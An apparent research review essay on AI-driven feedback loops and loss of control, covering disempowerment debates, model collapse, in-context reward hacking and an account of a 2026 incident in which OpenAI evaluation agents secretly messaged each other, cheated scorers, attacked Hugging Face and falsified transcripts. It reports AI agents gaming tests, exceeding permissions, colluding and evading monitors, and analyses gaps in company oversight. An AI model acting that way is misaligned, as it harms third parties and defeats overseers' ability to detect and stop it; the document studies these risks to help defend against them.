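Workers have often fought machines that threatened their livelihoods. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave such conflict almost entirely out of their accounts, include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and treat people as onlookers.

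Jedlička also objects that the mechanism is underspecified. How people respond to AI depends on what they think is happening, so widespread fear of job losses could start a political movement before many jobs had gone. He also expects the future to vary by region, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls AI companies more tightly. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, predict disempowerment that is "global and permanent".

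Jedlička is right that they say little about how people would fight back. But they do discuss regulation, elections and protest, and they give two reasons to expect these to weaken. People lose the power to strike when employers don't need them, and AI could help a government predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička's historical examples don't settle whether resistance would work. As he acknowledges, the Luddites and the Swing rioters had little lasting direct effect, and the machines spread anyway. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts from them.

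The timing of resistance therefore matters. People who organise while their work is still valuable could win laws or ownership rights that outlast their leverage, but if most people react only after losing their jobs, they may be too late. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong resistance would be, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong competition would be, so neither paper shows whether resistance would prevail over competition.

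Regional differences would help researchers test the model. If the European Union protected workers' influence at little economic cost, that would count against the assumption that competition forces everyone to follow. If it fell far behind economically and then abandoned those protections, that would be a strong example in favour of Kulveit and colleagues' model.

### What people hand over to chatbots

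The most direct evidence so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Claude models screened and rated the conversations. In a test set, more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases a day.

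The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users to send verbatim. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs or acted on them in 0.048% of conversations. In about another 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't reflect their values, and some said they regretted messages that Claude had written. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people don't always return to a chatbot to report what happened.

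Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or worse problems became more common over that period, even within the riskiest subjects. This doesn't prove that dependence grew, because the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

Users gave conversations with these problems a thumbs-up more often than average. This suggests a possible loop in which developers train AI to please users, who then hand over more decisions to it. To test one step of this loop, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit disempowering answers and used a standard preference model, which predicts what people will like, to choose among Claude's responses. Choosing more selectively didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common,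 so the preference model neither corrected the problem nor drove a runaway loop.

The study provides little evidence about influence over institutions. Someone who lets Claude write a breakup message hasn't lost leverage over an employer or a government. The study also rates help with purely technical tasks as harmless. A company that handed all its programming to Claude would therefore add almost nothing to the measured problem, although this is the kind of replacement that concerns Kulveit and colleagues.

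Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If those teams' decisions reflect human values less well, the economy could drift away from what people want even while people still hold the jobs. To test this, researchers would have to compare these teams' decisions with those of similar people working without AI, and see which teams grew.

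### Why job losses are not enough

Economists disagree about whether AI has already reduced employment among young workers. Even clear evidence that it has wouldn't confirm gradual disempowerment. As Bales notes, automation can also raise productivity and create new tasks, so displaced workers may find other jobs after a difficult period. If workers responded to job losses by organising and won new protections, their political influence could even increase for a while.

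Rising wages wouldn't refute the model either. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Employment figures also might not show a loss of influence, because an official who approves every recommendation from an AI system still counts as employed.

Job losses would support the model only if they reduced people's influence, and if that reduced influence then led to policies that caused AI to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Most of these measure how much AI does, not whether people can still get their way when they want something different.

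A better test would look at disagreements. Researchers could collect cases in which most citizens wanted one policy and AI companies wanted another, and record who prevailed. Inside firms, they could count how often managers overruled an AI system and how often their decision stood. The table compares what we would expect under ordinary automation and under gradual disempowerment.

| Indicator | Ordinary automation | Gradual disempowerment |
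|---|---|---|
| Wages as a share of income | Fall, then level off as new work appears | Keep falling as the economy grows |
| Public spending on education and health | Doesn't depend on how much revenue comes from wages | Falls after states begin to rely on AI profits |
| Policy disputes with AI companies | Voters win about as often as before | Voters win less often as their work matters less |
| Human vetoes in firms | Firms that keep them can compete | Firms that keep them shrink or give them up |
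| Help for displaced workers | Grows with the number displaced | Shrinks as displaced workers lose leverage |

Unresponsive governments might adopt AI faster, which would create a link between AI and weak democracy even if AI had not caused the weakness. To show causation, researchers would also need to show that a state's revenue changed first and that its treatment of citizens changed afterwards, by more than in similar states that still relied on wages for revenue.

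The model would face strong counterevidence if AI progress stopped while people still did a large share of essential work, or if firms with strong human control competed successfully for decades. The most informative evidence would come from states that drew most of their revenue from AI. If voters there still won as many disputes as before over a generation or more, that would show that institutions can serve people without needing their labour, contrary to the central assumption of Kulveit and colleagues.

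## Models that change the data they learn from or act on

The loop through wages, taxes and political influence could take decades to measure. Researchers can repeat other, faster loops in a laboratory. In these loops, a model changes the data it later learns from or acts on.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose a bank's model overestimates the risk that some applicants will default. The bank charges them more interest, which makes their loans harder to repay, so more of them default. When the bank retrains the model on the results, the model learns that these applicants are risky. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and study when repeated retraining converges.

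The simplest case takes one line:

next prediction = a + e × current prediction

Here a is the outcome if the model predicts zero, and e is the strength of the feedback. A prediction matches the outcome it causes only if it equals a/(1 − e). Each round of retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from that value by e, so e is the loop gain. Retraining converges if |e| is below 1 and runs away if |e| is above 1.

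Suppose 10% of applicants would default if the bank treated them as free of risk, and each point of predicted risk adds half a point of real risk. If the bank starts by predicting zero risk, its next predictions are 10%, 15%, 17.5% and so on, approaching 20%. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points, the predictions would be 10%, 22%, 36%, 54% and 74%, and would keep rising until nearly everyone defaulted or the bank stopped lending. If each point of prediction lowers the real outcome by more than one point (e below −1), the predictions swing ever more widely. This might happen if each traffic forecast sent drivers onto whichever road was clear last time.

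Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version that depends on three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Changing the model by one unit shifts the slope of the loss by at most εβ. The more sharply the loss curves, the less this shift moves its minimum, so the best new model moves by at most εβ/γ. This gain is below 1 if people's response to the model is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss.

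If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, if everyone does the opposite of what the model predicts, its predictions can alternate between 0 and 1 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns that the guarantee needs all the conditions. The loss of a large neural network generally doesn't have the required curvature, so the theorem can't show whether retraining one is stable.

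### Stable but harmful

In the example with e = 0.5, the bank's model ends up perfectly accurate. It predicts that 20% of applicants will default, and 20% do, although only 10% would have defaulted if the bank had treated them as risk-free. Like the steady leak in EleutherAI's model, this loop does lasting harm without running away. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which the stable point is arbitrarily far from the best one, and others in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two points are close together under the extra assumption that the loss can't change too quickly as the data change.

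*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to use three successive models to estimate the feedback, e. In the one-line case, e is the second change in the prediction divided by the first. The bank's predictions of 10%, 15% and 17.5% give 2.5/5 = 0.5, while 10%, 22% and 36.4% give 14.4/12 = 1.2. The bank could detect a runaway loop after two retrainings, long before most applicants defaulted. The method fails if conditions change for other reasons, such as a recession that begins between the two retrainings.

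Hardt also shows that developers can stabilise strong feedback by penalising large predictions during training. A penalty of size δ divides both a and e by 1 + δ, so any penalty above 0.2 stabilises a loop with e = 1.2. But this does not protect the applicants. With a penalty of 0.5, the bank's model would settle on a prediction of 33% while 50% of applicants defaulted.

The result is more encouraging for rankings, where only the order of items matters. Suppose clicks on a website depend 90% on how the model ranks an item and 10% on its quality. If developers rescale the model's scores to a fixed size after each retraining, the ranking still converges to one based on quality. By Hardt's measure, the gap shrinks by at least 10% a round, so closing nine tenths of it takes at most about 22 rounds. This assumes that a high rank helps good and bad items equally.

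Language models might create a similar loop with people's beliefs. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), models learn beliefs from people's writing, repeat them to users, and learn them again from what those users write. The hypothesis is that beliefs become less diverse and people eventually converge on false ones. The paper presents what it calls the first real-world evidence that such a loop reinforces users' beliefs. Reinforcement alone doesn't make the final beliefs false, though, and the paper doesn't settle how much people's search for new ideas would counteract it.

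### Models trained on their own output

A feedback loop can run without any users when developers train a model on text that an earlier model wrote. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a 2024 result from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who reported that indiscriminate use of such data causes "irreversible defects". In this process, which researchers call model collapse, rare events disappear first and the model's output becomes narrower and more repetitive.

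Rare facts can disappear when a model is trained on an earlier model's output. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences a model writes. If developers train the next model on 1,000 of those sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. Chance can also make a rare fact more common, but once the fact is gone, later models trained only on this output can't recover it.

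*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error: finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. Without them, a model trained entirely on its predecessor's output would copy that predecessor exactly. The loop's gain would be exactly 1, and old errors would neither grow nor shrink. In practice, each generation adds new errors to the old ones, so the total keeps rising.

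Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that most earlier experiments had replaced the old data in every generation. They think it more realistic to assume that old data stay available while new data accumulate. To compare the two, they use a linear model. The first version learns from T noisy observations of the real world. It then generates T new observations with fresh noise, the next version learns from those, and so on. The expected error after n generations is

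replacing data: C × n

accumulating data: C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

C is the first generation's error, σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise and d the number of input variables. The formula for replacement comes from earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. Under accumulation, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

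The table gives the error in units of C. The middle column gives approximate values for a variant in which developers throw away the old data but generate a larger synthetic set each time.

| Generation | Replace old data | Replace, with growing synthetic sets | Keep all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

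Larger synthetic sets slow the growth of error but don't stop it. Keeping the old data stops the growth, even though real data make up only a tenth of the total by the tenth generation.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found much the same with neural networks. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error rose with each generation when they replaced the earlier data with model output, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the earlier data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested whether later models drift from the first dataset, not from human writing. Models that generated molecular structures behaved similarly over eight generations.

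Images of faces were a partial exception. Replacing the data eventually reduced all the faces to one type. When data accumulated instead, error still rose, but much more slowly. Those models kept broad differences such as gender but apparently stopped producing details such as glasses.

### Bounded error and fresh data

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. In the linear model, ten batches of real data would reduce the error to about 0.1 units. The accumulated dataset gives an error of 1.55, about 15 times as high, so the accumulating models still collapse by the stricter definition. *Recursive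 Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly warns that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

Fresh human data can reduce the error as well as limit it. Hardt considers a model trained each round on a mixture of fresh data and its latest output. If 10% of the mixture is fresh, each round removes 10% of the existing error. The correction is much slower if developers also keep all the old data. If a tenth of the data added each round is fresh, the error remaining after t rounds is roughly proportional to t to the power −0.1. Cutting it tenfold would then take ten billion times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many if half the additions were fresh. A large archive therefore preserves old errors, even though it protects the model from new ones. Hardt's calculation leaves out sampling error, so it complements the linear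 model.

Recent reviews agree that the main remedy for model collapse is to keep real data in training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* says that collapse typically appears within a few generations if each round includes too little fresh real data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls continued use of human data the standard protection, and adds that relying on a few synthetic sources makes models more fragile than relying on many.

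Researchers disagree about how much synthetic data is too much. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, but it also cites a reply that many catastrophic scenarios assume unrealistic training methods. Both claims can be true, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. The leading laboratories seldom disclose in full how much synthetic text they use or how they select it, so outsiders lack the information they need to judge how close current models are to either problem.

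### Feedback without retraining

A language model can also change its own inputs while its weights stay fixed. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues described in-context reward hacking, in which an agent's repeated actions improve its performance on a target while making a harmful side effect worse. No training takes place between actions. Two mechanisms can produce this:

- In output refinement, the agent keeps rewriting its output in response to feedback. For example, an agent that tries to make its tweets more engaging may also make them more toxic.
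- In policy refinement, the agent changes its strategy after meeting an obstacle. For example, an agent that can't delete a protected file may remove the protection.

*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated both kinds of test on four models. Software scored the toxicity of the tweets, and GPT-4 judged whether agents had acted unsafely in simulated tasks.

| Model | Runs in which toxicity rose | Tasks with unsafe behaviour |
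|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 33% |

If toxicity had no trend, it would rise in about half the runs. The 55% for GPT-3.5 is close to that, but Wan and colleagues also tested the trend across runs and found a statistically significant rise for all four models. However, no real users saw the tweets. GPT-3.5 rated how engaging they were, so the feedback was one model's estimate of what people like.

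Wan and colleagues then varied the number of obstacles by capping the simulated tool errors an agent could meet at zero, one, two or three. GPT-3.5 acted unsafely in 10%, 14%, 32% and 8% of tasks, respectively. They suspect that with three errors the agent often gave up before doing anything unsafe. GPT-4 acted unsafely in 10% of tasks without errors and in fewer whenever errors could occur, apparently because it stopped when it couldn't finish a task safely.

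Competition between agents didn't clearly make toxicity more likely to rise. Toxicity rose in 69% of runs when several GPT-4 agents saw the most engaging tweet from each round, compared with 76% of runs with a single agent.

Developers can weaken the loop. Wan and colleagues had the agent list safety constraints before acting, then generate and combine several candidate actions and choose among them. In one test with three initial candidates, unsafe behaviour fell from 19% of tasks to 4% and helpfulness hardly changed, but the agent needed about five times as many model calls.

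### Tests on newer models

Newer models still exploit faulty feedback, though not all of them do so in every test. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played the word puzzle Wordle in series of ten games, keeping a memory from one game to the next. They could cheat by finding a hidden solution. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series. These three often needed several games to discover the cheat, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 didn't cheat at all here.

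The paper calls hacking "addictive", but repeated cheating doesn't show that the first instance caused the later ones. Some runs may have been more prone to cheating from the start, or the agent may have remembered where the solution was. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by erasing the memory of the cheat in half the runs and comparing the agent's later behavior.

Coding agents face similar problems because they revise their work after seeing test results. *COBALT* (2026) found that even recent models often adapt their code to incorrect tests. In an earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026), agents repeatedly optimised code. They improved the score they were optimising without improving performance on the real task in 74% of cases on one benchmark and 47% on another.

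The same thing can happen without an outside test. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model both wrote and graded essays, and its grades came to differ from those of human readers. This is reward hacking if the term means that a score no longer tracks quality, but Pan and colleagues' definition also requires a harmful side effect.

Pressure to meet targets can also make an agent behave badly without feedback from its earlier actions. Li (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 models on 40 scenarios with strong performance targets. The models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints at rates from 0% to 62.8%. A test of a feedback loop therefore needs to show that earlier rounds make violations more common.

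### Learners that exploit their influence

In the bank example, the model changes its own data by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether a learner would exploit such changes to improve its performance. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. For instance, a news recommender could become more accurate by predicting its readers better, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

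One of their tests is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 points more in the current round, but cooperating earns one point more in the next. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always defect. If it mostly cooperates, it has found a way to benefit from changing its own future situation. Cooperation here represents the strategy that the designers meant to exclude, even though the word sounds harmless.

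Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner was still optimising only for the current round, but selection favoured those whose past cooperation had improved their present score. As in the market experiment with arithmetic agents, no learner had to plan for cooperation to emerge.

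Cooperation also arose without a population of learners to select from. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, led to cooperation 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it mostly scored zero for cooperating after cooperating and lost half a point for defecting after defecting. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection.

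Krueger and colleagues largely prevented this by moving learners between copies of the game, so that each learner's cooperation benefited the next one to arrive. But this remedy didn't work well in their simulated news service. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster there, and also caused larger changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training increased these changes only above 60% accuracy, so a test on weak recommenders would have missed the effect.

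The experiments used very small learners in artificial worlds, and Krueger and colleagues built the shifting readership into the simulation. The results show that changing the training method can lead learners to exploit such influence even when the stated goal stays the same, but not how often deployed systems do so.

### Testing a loop over many rounds

A one-round test reveals little about a loop. In the Wordle experiment, a test that stopped after one game would have missed much of the cheating. Short tests also make safe and unsafe loops look alike. After three rounds, a gain of 1.08 per round increases a deviation to 1.26 times its original size, while a gain of 0.96 reduces it to 0.88 times. Random variation could easily hide that difference.

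Researchers should also vary the strength of the feedback. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) does this by training image-generating models for 20 generations with 10%, 50% or 90% fresh data. Several levels are necessary because the effect may not rise or fall steadily as feedback gets stronger. When Wan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the rate of unsafe behaviour was 10% with a limit of zero errors, 32% with a limit in between, and 8% with a limit of three. Comparing only zero and three would have missed the increase.

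Researchers could test an agent that writes advertisements by varying how much feedback it receives from earlier rounds. In a control group, the agent would write the same number of advertisements but receive feedback recorded from another agent's run. If harmful content increased equally in both groups, the agent's own feedback wouldn't be the cause. If it increased only with the agent's own feedback, researchers could estimate the gain from successive changes and look for the amount of feedback at which the gain passed 1. Some runs should include human reviewers to measure the gain after correction.

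None of the loops measured so far is catastrophic. The harms include toxic posts, worse images and code that passes the wrong test. Even a gain above 1 wouldn't show that these harms could grow enough to threaten society. Growth often stops at a natural limit. For example, a default rate can't exceed 100%, and an agent that already cheats in every game can't cheat more often. People also controlled these experiments and could stop them at any time.

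Model collapse may be one of the easier loops to interrupt. If a new model is worse than the old one, a laboratory can keep using the old one and go back to archived data. The effects of a loop that involves people are much harder to undo. A bank can restore last year's model in an afternoon, but this won't reverse defaults that have already happened.

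## Coding agents inside an AI company, analysed as a control loop

Researchers could stop the retraining experiments at any time. It is harder for a company to stop AI agents that write the code for its monitors and tests, because the agents' work can alter the means of stopping them. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied such a company in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, using safety engineering methods for finding accidents that can happen even when no single part breaks.

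Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control inside the company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes, in time to prevent serious harm. The changes may affect code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment. By this definition, a team that needs a week to reverse a change has lost control if the change causes serious harm within a day.

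### A company assembled from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a generic AI company from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from Californian and European law. They assume the company takes reasonable precautions. At least some agents work in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and people usually have to approve unusual commands and review code before it enters the shared codebase. Other AI models monitor the agents and pass suspicious cases to a small human team.

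OpenAI reports that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with human review about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. At Anthropic, people review roughly thirty summaries of flagged cases a week. Carlucci and colleagues asked what could still go wrong with such safeguards in place.

### Controls without a named owner

In Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), analysts check a description of how an organisation is supposed to work. For each control, they ask who carries it out, how that person learns whether it worked, and what it acts on, and they count a missing answer as a finding. No laboratory publishes a single description of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from their sources. Their analysis produced about 50 items, many of them gaps.

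The sources describe everyday enforcement, such as sandboxes and code review, in some detail, but they seldom identify who sets the policies. Four tasks have no named owner:

- keeping the rules on AI access to sensitive systems up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the summaries that Californian law requires;
- pausing or restricting a model that people no longer trust;
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

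The sources also do not name anyone who maintains the rules that the sandboxes and command filters enforce. Reviewers could therefore approve many small exceptions one by one without anyone considering what those exceptions together allow agents to do.

The sources don't name anyone who can withdraw permission from a model already in use. Carlucci and colleagues go further, reporting that a named officer can expand deployment but nobody has the same authority to reduce it. This overstates the gap, because according to their own table, the same officer can restrict the scope of deployment.

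The laboratories may have assigned all these tasks internally, but outsiders can't verify this from public documents. A critic of a runaway-feedback model therefore can't rely on corrections that only the company can check.

### A stop command that comes too late

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) represents the company as a hierarchy of controllers that send commands down and receive feedback from below. For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, or start or end it at the wrong time, and then look for possible causes. In this scenario, the safety team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the codebase.

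In one dangerous case, the order to stop an agent arrives after the agent has done harm. The alert may have waited in a queue, or the safety team may have recognised the danger at once but needed approval to act. Automated systems may also have pulled in the harmful code before the order arrived. Each of these could happen even with every component working as designed.

A language model suggested about 250 such causes, the researchers checked them, and another instance of the model grouped them into about 30 types. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that this method could skew the list or leave things out.

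*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* is more general than the June 2026 study, which gives more detail about one kind of organisation. It examines how the characteristics of AI could cause each part of a simple control loop to fail, including the controller's decision rules, its model of the process, the sensors and the actuators. Its worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, but engineers could apply its prompts to many systems. Fillingham worked on both papers, so their agreement about delays isn't independent confirmation.

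The earlier study doesn't fully address systems that have several agents, modify themselves or lack a single controller. Most runaway models involve at least one of these features.

### How delay makes a correction harmful

In the earlier example of a late correction, the deviation was already growing by itself. Delay can also destabilise something that would otherwise stay still. Suppose a company's monitor is slightly too lenient, and the staff adjust it by 1.5 times the error they see. If their information is current, then

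next x = x − 1.5x = −0.5x

The error halves at each step and changes sign, because they overshoot. If their information is one step old, then

next x = x − 1.5 × previous x

The table starts with an error of 1 and assumes that the late corrector has no information at first.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected on time | 1 | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
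| Corrected one step late | 1 | 1 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −1.25 | 1.75 | 3.63 | 1.00 | −4.44 |

The late swings grow by a factor of √1.5 (about 1.22) per step. In practice, the staff keep tightening the monitor after it has become too strict, then respond to old complaints about false alarms by loosening it too far. The causes Carlucci and colleagues list include overcorrection after an incident and repairs that add to the damage.

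Making a correction one step late narrows the range of strengths that work from between 0 and 2 to between 0 and 1. People with slow information should therefore correct more gently. A late correction with a strength of 0.5 still shrinks the error by about 29% a step. But if the error would at least double each step without correction, no late correction of this simple kind can control it. A controller with an accurate model can do better, because it can predict the present error from the old reading and its own last correction.

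### Safeguards that weaken together

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts with a system that works as designed and asks how ordinary variation in connected activities could combine to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities, including setting policy, writing code with an agent, reviewing it and monitoring the agent. They found four patterns:

- Several safeguards drift in the same direction. Over months, exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that never caught anything, and reviewers have more code to read.
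- The company upgrades the model overnight, but the monitors remain calibrated to the old one.
- Agents write code, and later agents read it as context for new tasks. Tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agents' judgement, so a systematic fault can become part of the standard for detecting faults.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

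If drift weakens several safeguards at once, the share of faults that gets past all of them can grow by a larger factor than any one safeguard's miss rate. If three independent checks each miss 10% of faulty changes, one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check's miss rate triples to 30%, 27 in 1,000 get through.

When agents learn from earlier agents' code, they create a feedback loop much like training a model on its own output, though the model's weights needn't change. Carlucci and colleagues don't estimate the loop's gain. Researchers could estimate it by adding a harmless but unusual coding habit to a test codebase and counting how many new instances each existing one leads to. They could also test the effect of explanations by hiding them from a random half of the reviewers and comparing how many planted faults each group finds.

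FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how work should happen. They therefore can't say whether any of the four patterns is occurring. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls.

### The July 2026 incident

That assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents that OpenAI meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

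Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior, concentrating on 7 to 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the researchers say the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions.

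OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and believed it would check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal an answer key. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents already had the correct answer through cheating and the scorer didn't check how they got it, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

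OpenAI could have detected the problem much earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents during training |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage that agents caused |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the affected service, which erases the messages; agents start a new message board |
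| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

The STPA findings fit this well, because a signal existed in May but the leaders who responded to the July outage didn't understand its significance. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production guardrails would have classified the incident as unsafe. OpenAI therefore had a suitable detector but hadn't used it where it was needed.

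The agents' speed made the delay worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 agent actions in four and a half days, or 2.7 a minute. At that average rate, agents would have taken about 80 more actions before even a review with a 30-minute delay. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in.

The June study anticipated relationships between agents less well. Its STPA diagram includes only one agent, although its source documents warn that agents might find unmonitored channels and use each other to bypass restrictions. FRAM also does not cover agents that tamper with evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated.

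### Influence without self-sustained growth

The incident supports the part of a runaway model in which AI systems influence one another. As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them soon joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code until another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

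The 90% figure may not hold for all of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, because it covers only those already using the message board, which may have been unusually willing to cheat. Researchers could measure the messages' influence directly by repeating the evaluation in a sealed environment, giving some agents a board full of messages and others an empty one.

Training may also have contained a slower loop. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced it. Unauthorised communication also became more common. If cheating earned rewards that led to more cheating, the loop had a return step, but OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of its gain.

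The evidence doesn't show self-sustained growth. The rise in participation followed OpenAI's launch of more agents on 10 and 11 July, and the attack declined on 12 July after many runs ended, including those of its main coordinators. Agents had also found little that helped them deceive the scorer. But the decline doesn't prove the activity would have died out. The independent investigation covered events only up to 13 July, and OpenAI reports that agents then targeted its own networks until 19 July.

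Agents created a new message board after OpenAI erased the old one, which is weak evidence of convergence. But they faced similar conditions both times, so this doesn't show that very different starting points would lead to the same result.

People also regained control. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and OpenAI stopped the evaluation runs and quarantined the main model's weights. Agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, and the effects of that leak may be permanent, but this is very different from people permanently losing the ability to stop AI systems.

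### Placing the incident on a warning scale

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposes a warning scale based on a method that intelligence services use to anticipate attacks. Analysts decide in advance which behaviours to look for, then collect documented cases. The seven behaviours are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation) and drift in a model's behaviour.

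| Level | Criteria, in brief |
|---|---|
| 0 | No cases of these behaviours |
| 1 | Cases only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
| 3 | Similar incidents across different uses, two or more behaviours together, or growing frequency or sophistication |
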